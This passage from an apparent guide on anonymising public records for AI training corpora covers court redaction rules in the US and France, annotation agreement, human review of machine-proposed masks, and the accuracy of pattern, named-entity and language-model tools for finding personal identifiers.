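Courts faced these choices before AI developers did, and some have written rules that a corpus builder will meet in the records themselves. The US federal courts use a short list. Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in December 2007 and applies to people who file documents in civil cases. According to the text on PACER, the courts' online records service, a filing may include only:

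- the last four digits of a Social Security or taxpayer number
- the year of a person's birth
- the initials of anyone known to be a minor
- the last four digits of a financial account number

The *Important Privacy Notice* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania gives "xxx-xx-1234" as an example of a redacted Social Security number and "A.B." as an example of a redacted child's name. The judge can order further redaction for good cause. The rule's list leaves out driver's licence and immigration registration numbers, so the committee that drafted the rule mentioned them as things someone might ask a court to protect.

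This standard is easy to apply, because two clerks will rarely disagree about whether a string of digits is a Social Security number. It seems best suited to preventing identity theft. It leaves adults' names, home addresses, occupations and illnesses in the filing.

Even the listed items can end up in the public record. The person who files a document must redact it, and the clerk does not have to check. The rule also exempts some material, including the official record of a state-court proceeding. People who file their own details without redacting them or sealing the document waive the protection, although they can ask the court for relief if they did so by mistake. A correction may come too late. *Protecting Personal Identifiers Within Court Filed Documents* (Domurad, 2024) warned lawyers that legal and business platforms increasingly download documents as soon as someone files them.

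Rule 5.2 limits online access to files in Social Security benefits and immigration cases. The public can read the full file at the courthouse but can see only the list of filings and the court's own rulings online. The drafters thought these files contained too much sensitive information for redaction alone. Requiring a trip to the courthouse preserves some practical obscurity for the file, but the rulings, which a corpus builder would most want, are still online.

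In France, what courts hide depends first on a person's role in the case. Courts must make their decisions available online free of charge, but Article L. 111-13 of the code on the organisation of the courts requires them first to hide the first names and surnames of all parties and of third parties such as witnesses and relatives. If disclosure would threaten the safety or privacy of these people or those close to them, the court must also hide any other element that identifies them. The judge who gave the ruling, or who presided over the panel, chooses what else to hide about parties and third parties, according to AHJUCAF's *La numérisation et l’anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation on the work of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Anyone with an interest can later ask the court to hide more details or to restore an extra detail that a judge hid.

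The highest court, the Cour de cassation, runs Judilibre, the database of published rulings, and advises judges on these extra details. It recommends a set of items to hide for each category of case. Judges nearly always hide addresses and identity numbers. In the most sensitive categories, they also hide company names and the dates of births, marriages and deaths. If the court heard the case in private, the public usually sees only the formal order at the end of the ruling, without the reasoning.

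French senators wanted to go much further and require courts to prevent "any risk" of re-identification. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, replaced that duty with the rule about names. Its sponsors argued that nobody could meet the senators' standard without erasing whole parts of the rulings, which would make them unreadable. The courts therefore call the result pseudonymisation, or partial anonymisation, and don't promise that it will stop readers from identifying the parties.

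Suppose the Hasketts sue over the harbour accident. An American filing could include all the personal details in the Starrow minute in full. A published French ruling would omit their names, and probably their address, but "a retired ferry pilot" and "the harbour accident" would stay unless the judge ordered otherwise. Former colleagues would recognize the couple from either document.

The French rule also differs from the role test in that it protects every party to a case. On its wording, that includes a mayor on trial for taking bribes, so a builder who wants the corpus to support political accountability cannot rely on rulings covered by the rule.

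### Hard cases

#### Junior officials

K. Maddox works for the council but does not decide anything in item 7. French politicians argued for more than a year about people in a similar position. By default, published French rulings show the names of judges, court clerks and lawyers. The president of a court can hide the names of judges and clerks to protect them, but judges' names are rarely hidden. French law instead makes it a crime to reuse the names of judges and clerks to evaluate, compare or predict how they work.

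In June 2025, UNSA-SJ and USM (2025), unions for court staff and judges, wrote to the justice minister to ask that both groups' names be systematically hidden. USM (2025) had argued the month before that publication puts judges under "insidious" pressure, and that anyone with the full set of rulings can build statistical models from them. A government bill of March 2026 would have granted the request. Opponents, including those behind an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, cited a clause of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man that gives society the right to hold every public agent to account. In *Amendement n° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) added that well-funded companies could rebuild the missing names from their own databases, so the measure would mainly deprive citizens and independent researchers of them.

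The lower house adopted that amendment and deleted the article. Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026) report in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* that a joint committee of the two houses left the article out of its compromise in July, although Bergantz and the two senators reporting on the bill supported the idea. The rest of the bill became law on 23 July, according to a justice ministry table, *Entrée en vigueur des dispositions pénales de la loi n° 2026-651* (Direction des affaires criminelles et des grâces, 2026).

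Both sides were arguing about what citizens may read. The question is easier for a training corpus, because anyone who wants to complain about K. Maddox can still look at Starrow's own minutes, and "the case officer" is enough for the model. A senior official who signs decisions in their own name is more like Councillor Birtles, so a builder could reasonably keep the official's name.

Some people have a formal role without holding any office. Another proposal in the Assemblée nationale concerned the people who represent workers and employers in French labour courts. They are unpaid and have ordinary jobs in the same local economy, and the proposal's sponsors feared that publishing their names could make it harder for them to find work. Understanding a labour court ruling requires knowing their role but not their names, so a builder can treat these representatives like Mr Wray.

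#### Sole traders

If Paul Wray repairs roofs under his own name, the business name "Paul Wray Roofing" also identifies him, and the business address may be his home. The Cour de cassation recommends hiding company names that contain a person's name, which prevents readers from using them to identify a party whose own name has been hidden.

Hiding every such firm would be a mistake in a corpus about public spending. If Starrow pays Paul Wray Roofing £40,000 to mend the town hall, residents have good reason to ask who got the money, so the trading name should stay but the address should be removed. If the firm appears only because Mr Wray used its headed paper to complain about the ramp, "a local business" can replace its name.

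#### People who have died

The GDPR protects only living people, so a builder could leave records of the dead in the corpus without violating the regulation. But those records also describe the living. A gazette notice about Mrs Haskett's late sister names Mrs Haskett as the heir, and a coroner's finding of an inherited disease reveals that the dead person's children may have it too. In *Favish*, the US Supreme Court recognised a family's own privacy interest in photographs of a relative's death scene. The French practice of hiding dates of death in sensitive cases also protects survivors.

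Most records are not updated when someone dies, so it can also be hard to tell who is dead. Archivists often assume a lifespan of 100 years when they have no better information. A builder can do the same, then check whether the remaining details identify a living relative.

#### The property under discussion

AOC distinguishes the address of a property that is the subject of a planning decision, which readers may need, from the home address of a person who happens to appear in the file. An example published with LIAAD's *XLMR-Council-Anonymizer*, a program trained on Portuguese minutes, instead masks the property's address.

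AOC's distinction works well for a new supermarket but not for 12 Quarry Lane, which is both the property under discussion and the Hasketts' home. The same overlap occurs in almost every application to alter a house. In these cases, whether to remove the address depends on how the record will be used. Starrow has to print it, while a company training a letter-writing model should remove it. A researcher mapping where councils allow ramps might keep the parish and remove the street, provided the parish is large enough not to identify the household.

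### Marking 120 Portuguese minutes

People have to apply these rules thousands of times and do not always do so the same way. *CitiLink-Minutes* shows how hard consistency is, even for a careful team. Campos and colleagues obtained 479 sets of minutes from 2021 to 2024 through agreements with six Portuguese municipalities, from the small town of Alandroal to the city of Porto. They chose 20 sets from each municipality, 120 in all, containing just over a million tokens.

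The sample was not random. The team took only minutes from the mayors' current term, included several types of session, and looked for meetings with 15 to 40 agenda items. They preferred public meetings, which tend to cover matters of wider civic interest. The 120 documents may therefore contain fewer private troubles than the 359 that the team left out.

Linguistics students annotated each document in four layers: personal information, facts about the meeting, the subjects discussed and the votes. The same name can therefore matter in more than one layer. In the paper's example, the students mark Porto's mayor, Rui Moreira, as a participant and link him to a vote in favour. The project needed these links because, as INESC TEC's *Greater transparency in local government decisions* explains, it aimed to show residents the position each representative took.

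To make the marking consistent, the team began with a pilot on ten sets of meeting minutes per municipality, and all four annotators worked through one document from each municipality together to agree on how to read the guidelines. After that, two annotators marked the personal information in each document, and a curator compared their versions and settled the differences, consulting the annotators or outside experts when in doubt. The team dealt with the remaining ambiguities in weekly meetings with two senior researchers.

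Despite all this, the annotators reached only moderate agreement on personal information. They agreed more on the subjects and the votes. The team used a lenient standard, counting two marked passages as the same if they differed by no more than one word. For example, "retired ferry pilot" and "ferry pilot" counted as a match.

#### What the agreement score measures

The team used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

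α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most words in council minutes are obviously not personal. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 phrases. Both mark 10 as personal, both leave 80 alone, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90% of the phrases, but most of those are phrases that neither marked as personal.

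The annotators have made 200 judgments, of which 30 are "personal" and 170 are "not personal". Two judgments drawn at random from these would differ with a probability of 2 × 30 × 170 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.256. The annotators agree nine times out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.10 and alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.256, or about 0.61. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data that score at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from scores between about 0.67 and 0.8, so this score is too low even for tentative conclusions.

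Alpha measures whether annotators agree, not whether they are right. If both annotators think a ferry pilot's old job is harmless, they agree perfectly, but Mrs Haskett can still be identified. Someone also has to find the cause of a low score before acting on it. In the voting layer, one pair scored only 0.41 on marking councillors who did not vote because one annotator had misunderstood the label. The curator corrected the result.

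Campos and colleagues think annotators probably disagreed about personal information because administrative information and occupations were not clearly defined. A curator can settle the dispute about the ferry pilot, but without a definition the next pair of annotators will have the same dispute about a retired lighthouse keeper. Developers who later use the marked text as an answer key will also inherit the curator's choices. The team is working on a more detailed set of types, which would also let it replace the asterisks that now stand in for every identifier.

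Other projects define their labels more tightly. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a scheme for medical records that defines a profession as an occupation, job title, educational field or named professional role. It has separate labels for employment status, such as "retired" or "unemployed", and for titles like "Dr" that stand next to a name. Annotators using it would know to mark "ferry pilot" as a profession.

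Annotators would still have to think about roles. "Case officer" and "councillor" are job titles, so the definition covers them just as it covers "ferry pilot". In a hospital record that may not matter much, because readers rarely need to hold anyone in it to public account. In council minutes, the annotator needs the definition to recognise an occupation, and then needs to know what the person is doing in the matter.

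### When staff check a machine's proposals

Marking everything by hand is slow, so AOC tried having a machine do a first pass. Catalan law requires councils to publish the minutes of their full meetings, and AOC's transparency portal received more than 8,000 sets of them in 2024. Councils publish personal data in minutes by mistake often enough that AOC deals with faulty documents almost every week.

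In the trial, which AOC began in 2025 with the technology company OMNIOS, a council employee uploads a document and selects the types of data to hide. A generative AI model reads the text and proposes masks, taking account of whether a name belongs to, say, a councillor or a person the council is fining. The employee then accepts, changes or rejects each mask, adds any the model missed, and downloads the finished version. The system records the criteria behind each mask so that someone can later check why a name was hidden. Councils can also give it a list of terms it should not mask.

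Nine municipalities supplied 52 documents for the test. Precision was 96%, so almost everything the system proposed to hide did need hiding. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall, was above 90%. AOC reports overall quality above 95% for the latest versions and names missed personal data as the main problem to solve before wider use, especially in documents with complicated or irregular layouts.

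The two scores give a rough idea of how much the system missed. With 96% precision, an F1 score of 90% would mean a recall of about 85%, or 15 missed details in every 100. AOC's F1 score was above 90%, so its system probably missed somewhat fewer. But 52 documents is a small test compared with 8,000 a year, and AOC's account does not include how many of the missed details staff then found.

That last number matters most, because missed details are harder for a checker to notice than wrong masks. If the system wrongly blacks out Councillor Birtles's name, the checker sees a black box in a sentence about a vote. A missed detail looks like ordinary text, so the checker finds it only by reading everything between the masks. AOC expects to save time because staff will no longer have to locate each item from scratch, but that work is how they catch what the system missed. A system that is nearly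 always right may make matters worse, because staff get used to clicking "accept". A council could test for this by giving staff some documents without any proposed masks and comparing what they find.

A second reader catches some of the identifiers that the first one misses. If each reader misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. In practice, the share is usually higher because people tend to overlook the same things. Either reader will spot a street address, but both may miss that a person's job, such as ferry pilot, can identify them.

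Who reads the records also matters. A clerk in Starrow may know that Low Fenning has only one retired ferry pilot, while an annotator in another city has no way to know. But the clerk reads one set of minutes at a time and will not see the compensation ruling that supplies the missing details. The Basildon case also showed that local knowledge is no guarantee.

The Cour de cassation saves effort by having staff reread only some of its decisions. Its own software hides the identifiers, and staff then reread the most important and most sensitive decisions, along with a small random sample of the others. This focuses their attention where a mistake would do the most harm, but it works less well for a sensitive detail in a routine case, such as a boundary dispute in which a neighbour mentions someone's psychosis. The random sample can show how often such cases occur, but it doesn't protect people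 in the decisions that staff don't reread.

The time needed rises quickly with the size of a collection. In the CitiLink pilot, having a language model propose the facts about each meeting, the layer the team considered easiest, saved roughly two hours per document. The Portuguese minutes average about 8,500 tokens, so just reading one, without marking anything, would take around 40 minutes at 200 words a minute. At that length, reading Catalonia's 8,000 documents once would take more than 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, which is manageable when hundreds of councils share it. A training corpus of a billion words would take the same reader nearly 50 years.

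## Finding identifiers automatically

Software does most of the searching in a large corpus, usually in stages. One program converts the files to plain text. Fixed patterns then pick out items such as identity numbers and email addresses, and a trained model marks names and places. Some builders add a large language model to flag anything in each passage that could identify someone. The later stages generally need more computing power per page, and a mistake in the first can spoil the results of all the others.

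### Getting the text out of the file

Many recent records are PDF files that already contain text. Ledberg and Thalén extracted 56,597 pages of Swedish compulsory-care rulings with pdftotext, a free utility. Such tools copy characters accurately but can scramble the layout. If a council lists grant recipients in a table, the surnames may come out in one block and the first names in another, far from the heading that identifies them. This leaves little context for a model that recognises names by the words around them.

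Scanned records need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text and makes mistakes. Developers usually judge OCR by its character error rate, roughly the share of characters it gets wrong. If the only mistake in a 500-character passage is "Hask3tt" for "Haskett", the error rate is only 0.2%, but a search for "Haskett" misses the name, even though any human reader would still recognise it. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) therefore adds measures of how well OCR preserves names and similar items.

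OCR errors affect some details more than others. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) tested two models on old German city directories, using either a correct transcription or OCR text. OCR errors lowered overall accuracy only slightly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became significantly worse at recognizing occupations and addresses, while its recognition of names stayed about the same. GPT-4o's performance declined more evenly across these categories.

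Newer OCR systems use models that combine vision and language, which can invent text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) studies these hallucinations in historical Uruguayan documents and notes that earlier research mostly dealt with misread, missing or extra characters. An invented but plausible name is harder to spot than a misreading like "Hask3tt", and it could attach Mr Haskett's injury to a different family.

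For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues built a model that flags individual words as likely OCR errors. They trained it on about 1,000 marked documents, including some government records. A dataset builder could use it to choose pages to scan again or leave out. But it has to examine every token, so it scales poorly to very large corpora.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression describes the shape of a piece of text, such as eight digits, a hyphen and four more digits for a Swedish identity number. Ledberg and Thalén used such patterns to find identity numbers, full birth dates and street addresses like "Storgatan 12B". Pattern matching takes so little computation that ordinary computers can run it over billions of words.

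A case number can have the same shape as an identity number, so many patterns also use a checksum, a digit calculated from the others. In the ten-digit form of a Swedish identity number, the last digit works like this for the made-up number 811218-9876:

1. Multiply the first nine digits alternately by 2 and 1, which gives 16, 1, 2, 2, 2, 8, 18, 8 and 14.
2. Add up all the digits of those results, which gives 44.
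3. Subtract 44 from the next multiple of ten. The answer is 6, which matches the last digit.

A random number in the right format has a one in ten chance of passing the checksum test, so the test removes about 90% of such false alarms. Changing any one digit makes a valid number fail, so a real identity number with one digit misread in scanning looks like a harmless reference. On scanned text, it is safer to remove numbers that fail the test too.

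Patterns miss any variant their author did not foresee. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) gives the example of payment card numbers, which run from 12 to 19 digits, so a rule written for one length misses the others. Starrow's reference P/2023/0417 needs its own pattern, and another council may number its files differently. Patterns also cannot find identifying descriptions such as "a retired ferry pilot".

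### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition software marks the names of people, places, organisations and similar items in text. It usually labels each token. In "Doreen Haskett asks", it might label "Doreen" as the beginning of a person's name, "Haskett" as its continuation and "asks" as neither. The model learns from texts that people have marked. It also uses context, so it can recognise a surname that wasn't in those texts because "Mrs" comes before it and "says" after it.

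Apart from the shortened date, the edited version of item 7 removed or replaced ten details: the file reference, "Doreen Haskett", "Mrs Haskett", her address, the parish, her old job, her husband's accident, Paul Wray, his address and K. Maddox. A typical recogniser might find seven of them and miss the reference, the job and the accident. It might also mark Councillor Birtles and Starrow District Council, which should stay. These results contain seven true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and three false negatives (FN), from which the standard scores follow:

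- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.74

Recall matters more than precision here because the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A false positive costs the developer a few words of training text, while a false negative can expose Mrs Haskett to everyone who receives the corpus. F1 treats the two alike. A tool with 60% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does a tool with those figures reversed. Some researchers therefore use F2, which gives recall more weight:

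F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The first tool then scores 0.82 and the second 0.64. Precision still matters, because a tool that masked every word would have perfect recall but leave no text to train on.

### Why a missed name counts for more than a missed date

Even F2 counts "Doreen Haskett" and "14 March 2023" equally, although the name identifies her by itself and the date only narrows the search. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, introduced separate scores for the two kinds of identifier. They built the benchmark from 1,268 English-language cases of the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators, most of them law students, marked what someone would have to mask to hide the person concerned, and classed each detail as direct or indirect. The benchmark uses three main scores:

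- **Recall on direct identifiers**, such as full names and case numbers.
- **Recall on indirect identifiers**, such as dates, places and nationalities.
- **Weighted precision**, in which unnecessary masks cost more if they hide informative words. The weight is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word from its context, so masking an easily guessed word costs little.

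For both recall scores, a detail counts as found only if the software masks every mention of it. If a tool masks "Doreen Haskett" but leaves "Mrs Haskett", it gets no credit because the remaining mention can still identify her. Annotators can reasonably disagree about what to mask, so the scores pool the choices of everyone who marked a document.

Scoring direct identifiers separately can reveal failures that an overall score hides. Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that combines patterns with named-entity recognition, found about 71% of everything that needed masking but only 46% of the direct identifiers. It missed all the case numbers, which anyone can use to look up the applicant.

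| Tool, on the TAB test cases | Recall, all identifiers | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | Precision (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default settings | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| General recogniser | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Longformer, trained on TAB cases | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The general recogniser caught the case numbers only because they happened to match its category for plain numbers. Pilán and colleagues point out that it would have missed references that mix letters and digits, as Starrow's do. The recogniser also masked so many laws, courts and procedures that more than half of its masks were unnecessary.

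The team trained Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, on other cases from the benchmark. To make it cautious, they counted a missed token as ten times as bad as a wrongly masked one. On the cases set aside for tuning, this raised overall recall from 0.86 to about 0.94 and lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.80. A builder can trade precision for recall in the same way with most trainable tools. The perfect score on direct identifiers comes from new cases at the same court, so a builder can't assume the same result on council minutes. On 553 Wikipedia biographies, the model still found almost all direct identifiers, but precision fell to 0.71.

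Later work supports giving names extra weight. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to rate how sensitive a text is and applied it to the TAB cases. Masking 1,612 direct identifiers lowered the average rating by 0.34 points, while masking 19,197 indirect ones lowered it by 0.23. Per identifier, masking the direct ones lowered the rating about 18 times as much on average. However, the ratings come from a model, and nobody tried to identify the applicants. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) measures what a reader could still infer about each person, in 15 categories, rather than counting masks. That is closer to what Mrs Haskett would want to know, because a reader might work out her old job from a sentence that never states it.

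### A recogniser trained on council minutes

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on labelled examples of one kind of text. LIAAD fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual model with about 560 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on the CitiLink minutes from six Portuguese municipalities. The training gave extra weight to rare categories of personal details. The fine-tuned model found 87.85% of the personal details in the test set, but the results vary widely by category.

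| Category | Mentions in the test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 208 | 96.43% | 95.45% |
| Case and administrative numbers | 169 | 85.96% | 90.00% |
| Positions and roles | 130 | 60.65% | 80.34% |
| Addresses | 62 | 69.57% | 77.42% |
| Dates | 48 | 90.20% | 93.88% |
| Locations | 31 | 71.43% | 64.52% |
| Other personal information | 18 | 34.78% | 44.44% |
| Companies | 8 | 83.33% | 62.50% |
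| Family relationships | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Occupations, vehicles, licence plates, artistic names | 0 | Untested | Untested |

Another four categories had between one and six mentions each. The published results list scores of zero for the untested categories, which could mislead a reader who overlooks the column of counts. The recogniser did miss all four mentions of family relationships, but this is weak evidence of how well it finds them, since a recogniser that found half of such mentions on average would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

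After the names are removed, details in the recogniser's weak and untested categories would still expose the Hasketts. "Her husband" is a family relationship, "ferry pilot" an occupation and Low Fenning a location. The recogniser has no separate category for an injury.

The result for names looks much better, but a set of council minutes can contain many names. Suppose a document names 20 private people once each, and the recogniser finds each name with a probability of 0.9545. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

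1 − 0.9545²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.39 = 0.61

About 61% of such documents would therefore expose someone. Repeated mentions increase the risk to each person. On the same assumption, a name that appears four times has about a 17% chance of being missed at least once.

The misses are not independent, because they have shared causes. A recogniser that misses an unusual surname on one page will probably miss it on every page, and a bad scan or a scrambled table can hide ten names at once. In the extreme case, the recogniser would miss all 20 names in 4.55% of the documents and none in the others. The average recall would be the same, but far fewer documents would leak names and each leak would be much worse. The true share of real minutes that leak names probably lies between 4.55% and 61%, and a builder can find it only by counting leaks per document. Clustering also concentrates the risk on the same people,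 especially those whose names were rare in the training text.

The test minutes come from the same six municipalities as the training text, and Campos and colleagues warn that models trained on their dataset may not work as well elsewhere. The answer key comes from annotators who agreed only moderately about what was personal. The recogniser also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it processes an average set of minutes in about 17 pieces, and a piece that contains "Haskett" may not contain the sentence that introduced her.

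Fine-tuning has helped with other records too. In *Sensitive Data Protection in Police Reports*, Souza, Santos and colleagues found that BERTimbau, a model trained on Brazilian Portuguese, did better than an older type of network, especially on rare categories.

Finding identifiers automatically takes a moderate amount of computing time. Vīksna and Skadiņa (2025) report in *Anonymise* that their tool, which combines a fine-tuned recogniser with patterns and lists, processed 100 files containing 4,917 segments of text in 22 minutes on a four-core processor. Assuming 20 words per segment, that machine would process a billion words in about five months, and a hundred such machines would take about a day and a half. A graphics processor would be faster.

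### Language models that judge context

A name recogniser marks "Alan Birtles" whether he is moving a motion or paying a fine. A large language model can read the whole item and follow an instruction to keep the names of councillors acting in office, as in AOC's trial. It can also look for details that fit no fixed category. The builder writes a prompt describing what to hide, and the model returns either a list of those passages or a rewritten text.

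#### The Swedish rulings

Ledberg and Thalén combined several methods on their 10,842 compulsory-care rulings. They ran Mistral Small 3, a freely available model with 24 billion parameters, on their own computer, so the unredacted rulings never went to an outside company. The process had four steps:

1. The model wrote an English summary of each ruling under set headings. The prompt told it to call the person "N.N." and leave out names and identity numbers.
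2. A named-entity recogniser searched the summaries for remaining names.
3. The researchers reviewed what it found, because it also marked the clinic Capio Maria and the illness Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome as people.
4. Patterns removed street addresses and identity numbers, and cut full birth dates to the month and year.

The researchers then read 542 summaries, 5% of the total, and found nothing that identified anyone. They also searched all the summaries for the name and identity number of the person facing care. They found no names and one identity number, which they removed.

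This is a strong result for direct identifiers, but finding no leaks in a random sample of 542 is still compatible with a leak rate of about 0.55%, or some 60 summaries. The full search could rule out most such leaks for the person facing care, but it did not look for relatives' names. The summaries still give the court, the date, and the person's age and sex, because the prompt asked for them. The model's task was also easier than cleaning a training corpus, since the summaries have about 70% fewer words than the rulings. A developer who wants a model to learn how judges write needs the full text, which has many more places where a name could be missed.

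Each summary took around 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 45 hours for the whole collection. At that speed, assuming 400 words a page, a billion words would take nearly three months. Rewriting the text in full would take longer, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time.

#### The Brazilian police reports

Police forces in Brazil publish crime statistics but withhold the written accounts, which contain personal data. In October 2026, Almeida, Botega and Lima published a benchmark, *Local Anonymization of Free-Text Robbery Police Reports in Brazilian Portuguese*, to test whether software could make these accounts safer to release. Experts marked the personal details in 996 robbery reports. The team first used patterns to remove structured items such as document numbers, then compared nine setups, including recognisers, language models run on local computers,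 combinations of the two, and the Presidio tool.

Their main score, "safety recall", is the share of personal details that did not leak. The best result came from hiding everything marked by either the recogniser spaCy or the language model Qwen3 8B. This combination reached a safety recall of 0.986 when averaged across categories (95% confidence interval 0.972 to 0.994) and 0.973 when every detail counted equally. Qwen3 alone reached 0.966, with a precision of 0.80, and left 96% of the text in place. The team recommends Qwen3 alone for general use under supervision, and the combination where leaks must be as rare as possible.

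Qwen3's F1 score was 0.826, which with that precision implies an ordinary recall of only about 0.85. The gap probably arises because safety recall counts every removed detail, even if the model mislabeled it. That is reasonable for privacy, but it means safety recall is not directly comparable with recall from other tests.

Qwen3 and the patterns removed 99% to 100% of names, documents, phone numbers and email addresses. Most of the leaks were locations, for which the Portuguese recogniser also had low recall. Neighbours may be able to identify a robbery victim from just the street corner and the hour. Almeida and colleagues say that the scores measure removal and do not certify anonymity.

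#### Where language models fail

A large general-purpose model can find less than a fine-tuned one. Campos and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts about each meeting, such as its date and participants, and to copy the exact wording. About 83% of what it returned was right, but it found only 16% of the items, while a fine-tuned BERTimbau found 96%. The task did not concern private details, and Google has since released newer models. Still, high precision with low recall would be a problem for privacy, where missing an identifier is worse than flagging too much.

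Language models seem to have a clearer advantage when identifiers take unusual forms. In *RAT-Bench* (2026), recognisers often missed names and addresses that were spelled out, and language models did better. To save money, a builder can run cheap tools on everything and a large model only on doubtful passages. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes another option, training a much smaller model on a large model's output.

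### General tools and OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Many builders will start with a tool someone else has trained. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data and can run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token, like a chatbot, then converted it to read in both directions and label every token in one pass. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, and users can adjust this step to favour recall or precision.

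Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token. The model in the Swedish project uses about 480 times as many, so Privacy Filter needs very roughly 1/500 of the computing per token. It also does not have to generate any text. This makes it realistic to run Privacy Filter on billions of words.

The tool looks for eight kinds of information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It should find "Doreen Haskett" and "12 Quarry Lane", but it has no category for her occupation, her marriage or her husband's injury.

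OpenAI measured a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94 for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of invented texts in six languages. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 benchmarks and found much weaker results on less familiar text. On invented legal questions, it had a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.31. The precision is low partly because the benchmark counts only the asker's details, so marking anyone else's is an error. Across five datasets, the model did best on email addresses, with an average F1 of 0.78, and worst on people's names, with 0.40. Presidio scored lower overall than Privacy Filter on every personal-data benchmark where Uppala compared the two. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, did better than Privacy Filter on legal, medical and financial text.

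OpenAI's stress tests show why automatic tools have trouble with tables. The company wrote sentences in which a clue such as "my home landline number" appeared before the personal detail, after it, or not at all.

| Recall of Privacy Filter | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |

When a column of phone numbers loses its heading, the text has no clues to what the numbers are. Extra spaces and line breaks, which PDF extraction often introduces, also caused errors. Recall was 63% on details with odd spacing. When a web address ran over several lines, the model marked parts of it as people's names.

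Identifiers are also harder to find in long documents. Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens, but within each layer a token draws directly on only the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after. When a text introduced a code word for an account number and used it much later, recall fell as the distance between them grew. Minutes that list applicants on the first page and discuss "applicant 3" on the tenth have a similar gap.

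OpenAI warns against treating Privacy Filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and advises extra caution with legal and government text. Its results suggest that fine-tuning can help. On the mixed legal and medical benchmark, fine-tuning on 1% of the training examples raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.88, and 10% raised it to 0.96. Uppala found that a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa overtook Privacy Filter without fine-tuning after about 100 examples in French, German and Spanish and about 500 in English. On medical text it needed about 1,000, and was then barely ahead. These texts are invented and have regular wording, so real minutes would probably need more examples. Still, spending a few weeks marking Starrow's own records may help more than choosing a better general tool.

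Other recent tools show the same trade-off between recall and precision. *Nemotron PII* (Steier, Manoel and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall of 92% and an F1 of 64% for NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII, which implies that about half of what it marks is not personal data. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a smaller model that recognises 42 types of detail and beat four other tools, including Privacy Filter, on the legal and medical benchmark. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten datasets to compare eight earlier systems and concludes that tools built for one kind of text perform poorly on others. A tool's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on public records.

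### Local names and smaller languages

OpenAI says Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, initials, and names that appear mainly with a title. Council minutes often use the last two forms, as in "K. Maddox" and "Mrs Haskett". Place names can also be mistaken for people's names, because many villages and streets share a name with a person.

In many languages, names also change form with grammatical case. The Latvian name Jānis Bērziņš becomes "Jāņa Bērziņa" in the genitive and "Jānim Bērziņam" in the dative, so software that searches only for the basic form will miss the others. If a record uses all three forms and the software misses one, the person is exposed.

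Evidence conflicts on how well Privacy Filter handles languages other than English. On OpenAI's invented texts, it had F1 scores of 0.93 in Portuguese, 0.90 in Russian and 0.88 in Arabic. On a benchmark of general text, Uppala measured only 0.07 for names in Portuguese, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, against 0.40 in English. The general text probably names many public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore, so the low scores probably exaggerate its weakness. But that should lower the English score too, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between languages. Uppala also found that the model doesn't consistently do worse when it has to split words into more pieces. Hindi words break into more pieces than Persian ones, yet Hindi scored much higher. Uppala suspects that the model was trained on too little text in some languages.

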